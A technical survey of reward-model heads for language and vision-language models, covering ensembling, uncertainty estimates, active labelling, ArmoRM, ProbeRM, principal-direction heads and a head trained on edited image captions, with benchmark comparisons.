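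Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, are more optimistic about sharing an encoder. They put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-weight encoder and used the lowest of the three scores. In reinforcement learning, this did about as well as three separate reward models of the same size and avoided the late decline they saw with a single reward model. Their description suggests they also trained the encoder. They did not compare it with reward models from different pretraining runs, so their result is compatible with that of Eisenstein and colleagues.

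The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so one ensemble member's scores may all be 100 points lower than the others'. If the ensemble takes the minimum score, it then always uses that member's score and ignores the rest. Averaging avoids this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent it when taking the minimum by adding a small penalty on (r_better + r_worse)², which pulls every member's scores towards zero.

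### Uncertainty from a single linear head

A linear head doesn't need an ensemble to estimate its uncertainty. Near its minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, and its curvature shows how firmly the data fix the head in each direction. The Laplace approximation therefore treats the plausible heads as a normal distribution around the fitted w, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian summed over the training pairs plus λI. The gap w·d between two responses then has standard deviation

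s = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

Suppose there are 1,000 training pairs and the two coordinates of d are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1 and 0.01. If the head's predicted probabilities are near 1/2 for most pairs, each pair has a weight of about 1/4, and with λ = 1 the curvatures along the two coordinates are 251 and 3.5. For a new pair, s is 0.06 if d = (1, 0) and 0.53 if d = (0, 1). If the predicted gap is 0.5, the order is almost certainly right in the first case but has about a 17% chance of being wrong in the second.

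*RewardUQ* applies the formula to the hidden state h of one response instead of to d, and counts a prediction as confident only if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. This can overstate the uncertainty, because h includes information about the prompt that cancels out when responses are compared. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the average hidden state of a group of responses from each one. This gives the uncertainty in how far a response scores above or below the group's average, including the probability that the sign of that difference is wrong.

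*RewardUQ* compared this Bayesian head with ensembles of small network heads, ensembles of LoRA models and a method without a reward head. It scored them on RewardBench by how often they were confidently right and confidently wrong. No method was best in every setting, but the choice of backbone mattered a great deal. On general Qwen3 models, the two methods with a frozen backbone did worse than the two that changed it. The frozen-backbone methods improved considerably on Skywork backbones, which had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, and the Bayesian head did best in most of those settings. The study didn't test whether the uncertainty estimates make reinforcement learning safer.

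The formula covers only uncertainty about w and assumes that the hidden states are adequate. If the backbone gives a correct and an incorrect calculation the same hidden state, d and s are both zero, so the head scores them as equally good, with zero estimated uncertainty.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Shen and colleagues use the curvature matrix H to choose pairs for labelling, and they recommend D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of H. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the determinant is the product of the curvatures. With curvatures of 251 and 3.5, a pair that adds 1 to the first raises the product by 0.4%, while one that adds 1 to the second raises it by 29%. The method therefore favours pairs that differ in ways the existing labels have hardly covered.

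Finding the exact best set of pairs from 20,000 candidates would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues estimate how much each pair contributes to the determinant and select the pairs with the highest estimates. They compared eight selection methods on stored embeddings from the same two Anthropic datasets, labelling 125 to 1,000 pairs at a time and retraining a three-layer network after each round. They used the network's last hidden layer as the features for H. D-optimal design and a variant that also takes earlier labels into account gave the best and most stable results. Smaller batches helped, and they are practical here because retraining takes only minutes.

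Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from active labelling. They used a 417-million-weight model to select 4,096 pairs from a large set of human comparisons, and none of their three selection rules significantly beat random choice. Unlike Shen and colleagues, they fine-tuned the whole network, and their selection rules were different, but the source of the labels may matter as much, since Shen and colleagues used reward models as annotators. Gleave and Irving suspect that with human labels, the pairs with the most uncertain predictions are often those on which people disagree, so one more label adds little information. D-optimal design may have the same weakness, since it also gives more weight to pairs with predicted probabilities near 50%.

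## ArmoRM and ProbeRM: several linear heads on a preference-tuned backbone

In the *RewardUQ* tests, heads on a frozen backbone performed considerably better when the backbone had already been trained on preferences. ArmoRM and Multi-Head ProbeRM both start from such a backbone. Their developers froze a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and replaced its single score with several linear heads, each named after a quality such as accuracy or safety. They hoped to rank responses better and show why one response beat another.

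### ArmoRM's nineteen heads

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM on an existing Llama-3 8B reward model. They saved the last token's hidden state h for each rated response and fitted 19 linear heads by least squares on a CPU:

minimise the mean of (w_k·h − rating_k)² for each quality k

The ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples and cover qualities such as helpfulness, honesty, verbosity, safety and code readability. Each dataset rates only some of the qualities, so the loss skips missing ratings. Because the heads share no trainable weights, training them amounts to 19 separate convex regressions.

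Ratings contain information that preference pairs lose. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings also give each head a meaningful zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss can't do. The disadvantage is that the prompt's contribution to the hidden state no longer cancels. A head can reduce its error by learning which prompts tend to get highly rated responses, which doesn't help it rank two responses to the same prompt.

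### The verbosity correction and the gate

Most of ArmoRM's scores rise with verbosity, so adding them up would favour long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each score:

r'_k = r_k − λ_k · r_verbosity

ArmoRM sets each λ_k so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, one of the rating datasets. For the four invented responses in the table, λ = 0.3 makes this correlation exactly zero.

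| Response | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Corrected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

D originally scored higher than A, but after the correction A scores higher. C still scores highest because it is much more helpful than expected for its length.

The correction is right only on average over the reference data. The same penalty applies when a prompt needs a long answer, and it may then be too large. The correction also removes any real tendency for detailed answers to be more helpful.

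A small network, the gate, then decides how much each corrected score counts. Its input is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which comes free with the forward pass because it doesn't depend on the response. Its output is 19 weights g_k, none of them negative, that sum to 1. The final score is

R = Σ_k g_k(prompt) · r'_k

Suppose A and C also have corrected safety scores of 0.40 and 0.20. For a mathematics question, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety a weight of 0.1. C would then win with 0.488 against 0.436. For a question about dangerous chemicals, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and A would win with 0.408 against 0.264.

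The gate has three hidden layers and about 6.3 million weights, compared with 78,000 in the heads. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on about a million preference pairs, keeping the backbone and heads frozen. With stored hidden states, training took less than ten minutes on one GPU. Scores are on a 0-to-1 scale, so the gaps between them are small, and the loss multiplies each gap by a trainable constant that starts at 100. At that starting value, a gap of 0.02 gives the higher-scoring response a 0.88 probability of being preferred, instead of 0.505.

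A gate can also handle the earlier example that a single linear head could not, in which some prompts call for long answers and others for short ones. It only needs some scores that rise with length and others that fall. But training the gate, unlike fitting the heads, is not a convex problem.

### Where ArmoRM's gain comes from

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the gate's output with 19 learned weights, the same for every prompt.

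| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets (half weight) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| ArmoRM, fixed weights | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| ArmoRM, gate | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |

The heads with fixed weights account for 1.3 points of the gain and the gate for the other 4.1. The first figure is small because a fixed weighted sum of linear heads is itself a linear head. The middle row is therefore a single linear head on the same hidden states, fitted to different data, and using 19 heads can improve on one only if their weights vary between inputs.

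The reason the gate helps so much is less clear. Both versions learned from the same million pairs, but the version with 19 fixed weights can learn far less from them than the one with 6.3 million gate weights. About 80,000 of the pairs come from a dataset of step-by-step mathematical solutions, which may have helped directly with Reasoning. A useful control would be a network of the same size that scores a response from its hidden state, trained on the same pairs without any attributes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't report one, so the gain could come from the extra data and capacity as much as from weighting named qualities by prompt.

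ArmoRM does less well on newer benchmarks. In the ProbeRM paper, it scored 65.4% on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick one correct response out of four, and 67.6% on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions, it scored 53.4%, barely better than guessing. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-head reward model of the same size, scored 71.5%, 70.0% and 60.8% on the same benchmarks.

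Adding attribute scores can even make a reward model worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a preference model and an attribute model separately on Gemma-2B and combined their scores. They tested the combined score with best-of-N on prompts from a new source, using a larger reward model as the judge. Because the attribute model was weak, the combined score picked worse responses than the preference model alone.

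To fix this, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of head jointly on one shared backbone, which beat all their baselines. After joint training, the preference head alone did about as well as both kinds of head combined. The attribute ratings had apparently helped by improving the backbone's features, which can't happen when the backbone is frozen. But the experiment didn't include an ArmoRM-style model, so it doesn't show that joint training beats fitting attribute heads to a frozen, preference-tuned backbone.

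### Multi-Head ProbeRM

ProbeRM, from November 2026, has five heads and no gate. Wang, Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3 with LoRA on 95,017 preference pairs, then froze it and fitted linear heads on 9,400 of those pairs.

The heads' targets come from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote draft rubrics for 70 preference pairs and revised each until Qwen3-8B, using it, picked the response people preferred. The researchers removed near-duplicates, and GPT-6.1-Sol condensed the rest into 25 criteria under five headings: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context. GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash then graded every response from 1 to 5 on each heading, and the average of the two grades became the target.

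At each of six layers, the features are the hidden state at the end of the response and the average over the response's tokens. This gives 30,720 numbers for Qwen3-4B and 49,152 for Qwen3-8B. Wang, Wu and colleagues standardise each number across responses, which suits heads that predict absolute scores, since no differences enter the loss. Each head computes

score_k = 1 + 4σ(w_k·z + b_k)

where z is the standardised feature vector. The function σ keeps the score between 1 and 5. It also makes the fitting problem non-convex, because the error flattens out when w_k·z + b_k is very large or very small. ArmoRM's plain least squares doesn't have this problem.

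The training set has only 18,800 responses, fewer than the number of features, so a head could fit even random grades. The researchers therefore kept the version of each head with the lowest error on 1,200 held-out responses. The final reward is the plain average of the five scores.

They tested ProbeRM on the three public benchmarks above and on 1,000 pairs of responses from educational applications, which professional teachers had judged.

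| Model | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Education | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeRM, Qwen3-4B | 68.2% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 61.5% | 66.0% |
| ProbeRM, Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 65.4% | 53.4% | 67.6% | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| Skywork, 8B | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 56.5% | 64.7% |
| GLM5.3-flash, prompted as a judge | 68.8% | 61.6% | 79.9% | 60.1% | 67.6% |

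ProbeRM has the best average, though Skywork beats it on RewardBench 2 and GLM5.3-flash beats it on RM-Bench. Its lead over ArmoRM and Skywork may come partly from its backbone, since Qwen3 is newer than the Llama 3 models they use.

ProbeRM is much faster than judges that write out their reasoning. Scoring all four test sets took 1,351 seconds with the 4B model and 1,997 seconds with the 8B model. AutoRubric, which prompts the same Qwen3 models with a written rubric, took 17.5 and 20.7 times as long. OpenRubric, which writes a new rubric for each request, took 4.5 and 4.2 times as long on the education pairs. On JudgeBench, two judges trained to reason at length took 54 and 312 times as long as the 8B model.

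These savings come from not generating text, so any reward model with an ordinary head has them. Four such models with 7 or 8 billion parameters needed 1,626 to 1,806 seconds, slightly less than ProbeRM's 8B version. Producing ProbeRM's five scores therefore takes only a little longer than producing one score, and far less time than writing a judgment.

### Graded scores against preference labels

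Removing parts of ProbeRM is more informative than comparing it with other models, because the backbone stays the same. The table gives the average over the four test sets.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full ProbeRM | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| One head trained on the average grade | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| Last layer only | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| End-of-response states only | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| Averaged states only | 64.0% | 65.9% |
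| Five heads on Qwen3 without preference training | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| First-stage reward model's own score | 61.3% | 62.5% |

ProbeRM beat the first-stage reward model by 4.8 points with the smaller backbone and 5.6 with the larger one. The second stage changes no backbone weights, so the hidden states already contained information that the first-stage score didn't use.

This gain most likely comes from the grades themselves. One head trained on the average grade achieved 4.6 of the 4.8 points and 4.5 of the 5.6, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having five heads. Reading six layers also adds little, since the last layer alone came within a point of the full version. Sampling error in these averages is roughly 0.7 points, so several of the smaller differences may be noise.

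The row without preference training supports this explanation. Heads fitted to graded responses on plain Qwen3 beat the reward model trained on 95,017 preference pairs by about 3.5 points at both sizes. Preference training the backbone first added only 1.3 points at one size and 2.1 at the other. So 9,400 pairs with detailed grades from strong language models produced better scores than about ten times as many pairs with only a preference label.

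This comparison could be misleading for two reasons. The first-stage model may be a weak baseline, since its 8B version scored about two points lower than Skywork. The graders are also much stronger models than Qwen3, so the grades may help because of the graders' strength and not because they are more detailed than preferences. Wang, Wu and colleagues could separate these two explanations for the grades' benefit by turning the same grades into preference pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry head to the same frozen features.

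### Do the heads measure what their names say?

A head trained on honesty ratings learns whatever in the hidden state predicts those ratings. If honest answers in the training data also tend to be long or well written, the head can get a low error partly by measuring length or style, which is why ArmoRM needed its verbosity correction.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested ProbeRM's heads on deliberately damaged responses. DeepSeek-4.1-flash edited 200 good responses in five ways, each meant to harm one quality, and human reviewers corrected the edits. The table shows the average drop in each of the 4B model's scores.

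| Quality harmed | Accuracy score | Compliance score | Clarity score | Coverage score | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Compliance | 0.332 | 0.633 | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.578 |
| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.174 |

In every row, the score for the harmed quality fell the most, so the five heads produce distinct scores. The researchers describe the scores as "causally faithful". The scores also track differences between the graders' five grades. After the part predicted by the other four qualities was removed, each score correlated with its own grade at 0.59 to 0.79.

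The results are less favourable when the same table is read by column. Making a response unclear lowered its accuracy score by 0.630, four times as much as adding factual errors did. Coverage, fidelity and compliance scores also fell more for unclear writing than for the faults they are meant to detect. A user who sees a low accuracy score therefore can't conclude that the response contains errors. The edits may explain some of this, because the clarity edits may have done more damage than the others, and a badly garbled answer may really be less accurate. The test would be more convincing if people had rated how severe each edit was.

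The online model card for ArmoRM, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, gives an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the response lists nine words. The five HelpSteer heads predict the human ratings fairly well, with errors of 0.1 to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But after the gating and verbosity correction, the weights largest in magnitude in the final score are 0.199 on code complexity, −0.109 on verbosity and 0.079 on instruction following. Code complexity can't be a reason to prefer one list of synonyms to another. The gate was trained only to predict preferences, so it gives weight to a head whenever the head's output helps with that prediction, regardless of the head's name.

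In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) analyzed ArmoRM and Skywork using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. A linear head's score is a sum of contributions from the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, so Nadaf could list the ten parts that contributed most for each of four kinds of pair, such as safety and correctness. The lists for different kinds of pair shared 82 to 100% of their entries in Skywork, but only 43 to 67% in ArmoRM. Nadaf interprets the lower overlap as a sign that ArmoRM's multi-attribute design uses different parts of the network for different qualities.

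That interpretation is doubtful. ArmoRM's backbone was trained on a single preference score and stayed frozen when the 19 heads were added. Nadaf's analysis also averages the 19 heads into one direction, which leaves out the gate. The difference could therefore come from the two backbones or from the averaging. Comparing ArmoRM with its backbone's original head would help settle this.

Nadaf also found that a part's contribution to the score doesn't show how much the score depends on it. To measure dependence, he replaced each part's output for the better response with its output for the worse one. In ArmoRM, the rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing its output was −0.28, 0.13 and 0.08 in three tests, each with a single pair. A late layer can add a lot to the score while only passing on what earlier layers computed. ArmoRM also seemed to reward confident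 wording and heavy formatting, but Nadaf tested each bias with only two pairs.

Nadaf's experiments don't test the 19 heads individually, so nobody has shown whether, for example, the honesty head responds to honesty. ProbeRM's editing test would also work for ArmoRM and take little computation.

### Preference directions without attribute labels

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, get many heads, which they call Decomposed Reward Models, from ordinary preference pairs without any ratings. They freeze a backbone, compute the difference vector d for about 550,000 pairs, and apply principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Each direction w serves as a linear head. Its sign is arbitrary, so −w is also a candidate.

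The method adapts to a new user by computing each head's Bradley-Terry loss on a few of the user's preference pairs and weighting the heads in proportion to e^(−loss). This requires no further training, and the weights vary by user rather than by prompt as they do in ArmoRM.

Luo and colleagues justify the method by arguing that the best head is approximately one of these directions. The argument has a gap. For small weights, the average log-probability of the correct order is approximately

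−log 2 + ½ w·μ − ⅛ · (mean of (w·d)²)

where μ is the mean difference vector. They set μ to zero, which removes the term that rewards w for pointing towards better responses. Among heads of length 1, what remains is largest along the direction in which the differences vary least, because the last term is negative. The derivation therefore gives no reason to prefer the directions with the most variation.

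On RewardBench, the direction with the most variation scored slightly higher than a trained linear head, with 73.5% against 73.3% on a Gemma-2B reward model backbone and 86.9% against 86.2% on a Llama-3 8B one. This is probably because the backbones had already been trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes better and worse responses apart along the original head's direction.

Other directions seem to capture narrower preferences. With Gemma-2B, the tenth direction ranked 96.4% of humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for the trained head. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 heads using the test pairs, which inflates such results. But with 80 pairs, the best of 100 random guessers would get only about 65%, even if each one's reversed answers also counted, so selection can't explain the whole difference.

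The adaptation test is a fairer comparison. It used five pairs for each of five qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour, and tested on a benchmark of context-dependent preferences.

| Heads | Adapted to five pairs | Gemma-2B reward model | Llama-3 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | No | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads, uniform weights | Yes | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian weights | Yes | 77.1% | 87.5% |
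| 100 principal directions | Yes | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With Gemma-2B, the better set of random heads beat the trained head by 13.4 points, and the principal directions beat it by 18.6. Much of this gain comes from adapting to the five pairs, which the trained head didn't use. With both backbones, the principal directions scored 5 to 6 points higher than the best random heads.

The method also works on a backbone without reward training, but less well. With the chat model Gemma-2-9B, it reached 79.6% on the same test, about 10 points lower than with the much smaller Gemma-2B reward model.

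These heads have no names that could be misleading, as the name of ProbeRM's accuracy score can be. They are also harder to interpret, and Luo and colleagues did not check what each one responds to. Principal component analysis makes the directions perpendicular whether or not people's preferences are. The weights chosen for storytelling and for humour correlated at about 0.87, so a recognisable quality is probably spread over many heads, and each head probably mixes several.

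## A vision-language reward model with 2,048 trained weights

The reward model that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 uses Qwen3-VL as its backbone, a general model for images and text with no training as a judge. Its head is trained on true and deliberately falsified image captions, and has 2,048 weights when the backbone is the two-billion-weight (2B) version. ArmoRM and ProbeRM, by contrast, both combine a preference-tuned backbone with heads trained on quality ratings.

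### Training pairs from edited captions

The better response in each pair is a caption that a person wrote for a photograph, and the worse one is an altered copy. For example, a program changes "two distinct rings" in one caption to "three distinct rings", so the caption reads just as well but is false.

Most of the experiments use a set of 15,000 pairs. Half the edits in this set change one colour, number or spatial word in this way, and another 15% change every such word. The rest replace the end of the caption with the end of another image's caption, shuffle the sentences and drop some, or replace the whole caption with another image's. These are simple text operations, so one CPU core can produce 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds.

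The frozen backbone processes the image, the prompt and a caption. Li and colleagues average the caption tokens' hidden states at one intermediate layer, and a linear head without a bias turns the average h into a score, r = w·h. The head trains on groups of eight images with this loss:

loss = mean over i and j of −log σ(β(r_i − r'_j))

Here r_i is the score of the real caption for image i, r'_j is the score of the edited caption for image j, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Eight real and eight edited captions give 64 comparisons. Eight of these compare a real caption with its own edited copy. The other 56 compare captions from different images, and the backbone processes each caption with its own image. With ordinary preference pairs, the scores for each prompt can all shift by a separate arbitrary constant, but comparisons across images leave only one such constant for the whole dataset.

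The idea came from work on text by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, they cut web pages about mathematics into passages and trained whole reward models, not just heads, to score a passage's real continuation above those of other passages in the same batch. Training on 11 million tokens raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points. The gain was only 0.8 points when they cut only at sentence boundaries, which left less closely related passages in each batch and so made the wrong continuations easier to reject.

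Edited captions are hard to reject because they keep the topic and change only the facts. Li and colleagues work out what an ideal scorer, not limited to a linear head, would learn from each kind of pair. If the worse response is always another image's caption, the ideal score measures only how closely a caption's topic matches the image. True and false captions on the same topic then get the same score, if errors are equally common on every topic. If the worse response is a copy with its truth reversed, the scores of the true and false versions differ by log(η/(1 − η)), where η is the share of real captions that are correct. For η = 0.9, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2.

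### Results on three benchmarks

The main test was VL-RewardBench, in which a judge must pick the better of two responses to a question about an image. The table gives accuracy for heads on four sizes of Qwen3-VL and for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that many researchers have used as a judge. The last row gives the accuracy of scoring each response by how likely the 2B backbone is to write it, without further training.

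| Judge | General (181 pairs) | Hallucination (749) | Reasoning (317) | All pairs | Mean of the three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| 32B head | 47.5% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| 8B head | 42.5% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| 4B head | 42.0% | 77.4% | 60.6% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| 2B head | 42.5% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 66.9% | 59.2% |
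| 2B backbone, untrained | 52.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 56.9% | 55.0% |

The 32B head beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points over all pairs, but the whole lead comes from hallucination pairs, where one response describes something that isn't in the image. Because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the test, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, recommend the mean of the three category scores. By that measure the lead is 2.5 points. Some of the hallucination pairs also come from a dataset whose worse responses are correct descriptions with errors added, much like the head's training data. Scores below 50% on general questions are less surprising given that the benchmark's creators kept only pairs that four small models had all misjudged.

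The head and GPT-4o perform about equally on the other two benchmarks. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) covers areas such as correctness, knowledge, reasoning and safety. On its 4,711 released pairs, the 32B head scored 73.3% and GPT-4o scored 72.8%. In MMRB2, from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), many of the responses are images. The head scored 59.9% on it and GPT-4o scored 59.7%.

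GPT-4o is no longer a demanding baseline. Hu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for judging current models, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.3% in their tests. On VL-RewardBench, *BaseReward* reached 82.2% with a 7B backbone and 2.8 million preference pairs. Some of that lead may come from memorisation, because BaseReward's training data include RLAIF-V, and Li and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs overlap with that dataset.

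The choice of layer made the largest difference. For the 4B backbone, Li and colleagues found that using the layer six below the last, instead of the last layer, raised accuracy by 5.8 points, from 57.5% to 63.3%, on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, including correctness and coding. The gain was smaller across all of that benchmark's categories (2.8 points) and on VL-RewardBench (2.1 points).

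The method is unsupervised only in how it trains the head, because choosing the layer required labelled preference data. Picking one of a few dozen layers takes far fewer labels than training a reward model, and a developer with no labels could use the last layer and lose a few points. The choice still needs care because a quick search can mislead. In a search with 8,000 pairs per layer, the last token's hidden state did better than the average hidden state on three of the four backbones, but it did 7.5 points worse in a full training run.

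Most other settings had little effect on the benchmark score. It stayed almost the same across the 540 optimizer settings mentioned earlier, which took about nine GPU-minutes in total to run on stored hidden states. Changing every editable word in a caption instead of one raised accuracy on held-out training pairs from 82.0% to 99.6%, but raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench only from 67.3% to 68.1%.

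The backbone mattered more. With the same recipe, a head on GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, scored 60.2% on VL-RewardBench, only 3.2 points above its untrained backbone.

Li and colleagues estimate that training only the head takes about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning, but they leave out the backbone, which must still process each caption once. Their full fine-tuning runs go through 15,000 pairs almost seven times, and each pass takes three times as much computation as running the backbone without training it. Storing the hidden states and training a head on them would therefore take about a twentieth of the computation of full fine-tuning.

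### How the pairs determine the head

The best w points along a weighted average of the difference vectors, so the choice of edits determines what the head rewards, even when every edit makes a caption false.

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 when a caption names the right objects and 0 otherwise, and a second does the same for colours. If 75% of the edits change an object and 25% change a colour, a penalty of λ = 0.1 (with β = 1) gives w = (1.44, 0.78). Reversing the proportions gives w = (0.78, 1.44). Both heads score a true caption above any copy with a wrong object or a wrong colour, so they tie on a benchmark made of such pairs. But they rank a caption with a wrong colour and a caption with a wrong object in opposite orders, with the first head scoring the wrong-colour caption higher.

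Li and colleagues found a similar split in practice. They used CLIP to measure how much each edit reduced the match between image and caption. They then trained one 2B head on the quarter of the pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the two heads scored 60.3% and 59.7%, respectively. On VL-RewardBench, the first head did better on hallucination pairs (78.4% to 72.0%), and the second did better on reasoning pairs (63.4% to 56.8%).

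The two heads may differ because one trained on errors early in the caption and the other on late ones, rather than because of how visible the errors are. CLIP takes only 77 tokens, while the captions average 150 words, so in 43% of the pairs the edit comes too late in the caption for CLIP to process. The quarter with the smallest drops probably contains many such pairs.

Training on more extreme pairs produced a harmful reward. With a person's caption as the better response and the policy's caption for the same image as the worse one, the head's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was 36.0%, well below chance. In best-of-16 selection, it also picked captions with invented objects more often than random selection did. Li and colleagues conclude that the head had learned to distinguish human writing from a model's, which does not help when a model wrote both responses.

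On Multimodal RewardBench's safety pairs, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. Response length probably explains much of this gap. In repeated runs, the correlation between reward and response length was −0.57 for 2B heads and +0.44 for 8B heads, and the safer response is presumably often the shorter one, such as a refusal. A head can therefore score very high or very low on these pairs without measuring safety.

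This happened even though about two-thirds of the edits leave a caption's length unchanged. If the hidden state encodes length along one direction, a pair of equal-length captions gives no information about the weight in that direction, and a penalty alone would keep that weight at zero. But seven-eighths of the comparisons are between captions of different images, and those captions differ in length for reasons unrelated to truth. These differences enter the average that determines w, and their effect depends on the backbone, so matching lengths within each pair is not enough to prevent length bias when the loss also compares across pairs.

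Including the safety pairs changes which backbone scores higher. The 2B head beats the 8B head on Multimodal RewardBench as a whole, 70.8% to 65.9%, but trails it on the five categories other than safety, 60.2% to 65.8%.

### What the frozen head misses

The head scored 59.9% on MMRB2. The 32B backbone itself scored 64.6% when Hu and colleagues gave it both responses and a written rubric and asked which response was better. The backbone can evidently use information about quality that a linear head trained on captions doesn't extract. Part of the difference may come from the backbone having both responses in its input at once, as TinyRM does.

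Unfreezing the backbone also helps when the training pairs are ordinary preference data. Li and colleagues trained the 2B model on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V and compared the result with heads trained on the same number of caption edits. RLAIF-V contains curated comparisons by AI judges. Full fine-tuning here means training everything except the image encoder. The last column leaves out the VL-RewardBench pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V.

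| Training pairs | Trained part | Multimodal RewardBench | Five categories | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Head only | 57.7% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Full fine-tuning | 68.6% | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| Caption edits, mixed types | Head only | 68.2% | 58.4% | not reported |
| Caption edits, one word each | Head only | 67.3% | 57.4% | 74.7% |

Full fine-tuning gained 10.9 points overall and 6.9 on the five categories. The head trained on a frozen backbone hardly learned from RLAIF-V, ranking only 55.1% of held-out pairs correctly. Heads trained on caption edits ranked 82% to 92% of held-out edits correctly. Caption edits work well for these heads because the backbone's features already separate true captions from false ones. The edits are also more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V responses, which gave the heads more text to learn from.

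The benefit of unfreezing the backbone did not extend to artificial training pairs. In an earlier series of runs, the 2B model fine-tuned on mixed caption edits scored 58.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, 10 points below head-only training. Part of the gap comes from a low safety score, which Li and colleagues again attribute to length. Freezing may help by limiting how well the model can learn the quirks of artificial errors, but this is only a guess because the two runs used different settings.

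### Benchmark accuracy and best-of-N

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark rank, and some evidence supports this. Li, Wei and colleagues used six judges to pick the best of eight answers to exam questions with images. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench had a correlation above 0.9 with the improvement in the selected answers. Hu and colleagues report correlations above 0.8 for seven judges on MMRB2.

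Among the heads that Li and colleagues trained, benchmark accuracy didn't predict best-of-N gains in either direction. This can be consistent with the strong correlation found in earlier tests, because those tests covered judges of very different ability. A correlation across such a wide range is little help in comparing two reward models whose accuracies differ by a point or two. The earlier judges were also general models that compared answers directly, while Li and colleagues trained their heads on artificial errors.

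In one test, an 8B model answered each of 500 hard questions about images 16 times, and its most common answer was right 66.8% of the time. Selecting answers with the 2B head raised this to 77.6%, but the 8B head, which scores higher on VL-RewardBench, raised it only to 74.0%. The untrained 2B backbone reached 76.0%, not significantly worse than the trained head. On the standard benchmarks MathVista and MMMU, the most common answer was 1.4 to 3.8 points more accurate than the head's choice. A reward model is useful for this kind of selection only when the policy is often confidently wrong, and a benchmark of fixed pairs can't measure how often that happens.

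The heads trained on edits did not lower the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image (CHAIR) compared with greedy decoding, in which the policy writes only its most likely caption.

To find out why, Li and colleagues added edited copies to the policy's captions. Every scorer ranked the original above its copy at least 93% of the time. But the gap between their scores was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the scores in a set of candidates, so other differences between captions could easily outweigh an error. Recognising that one edit has made a caption worse is easier than finding the most truthful of 16 different captions.

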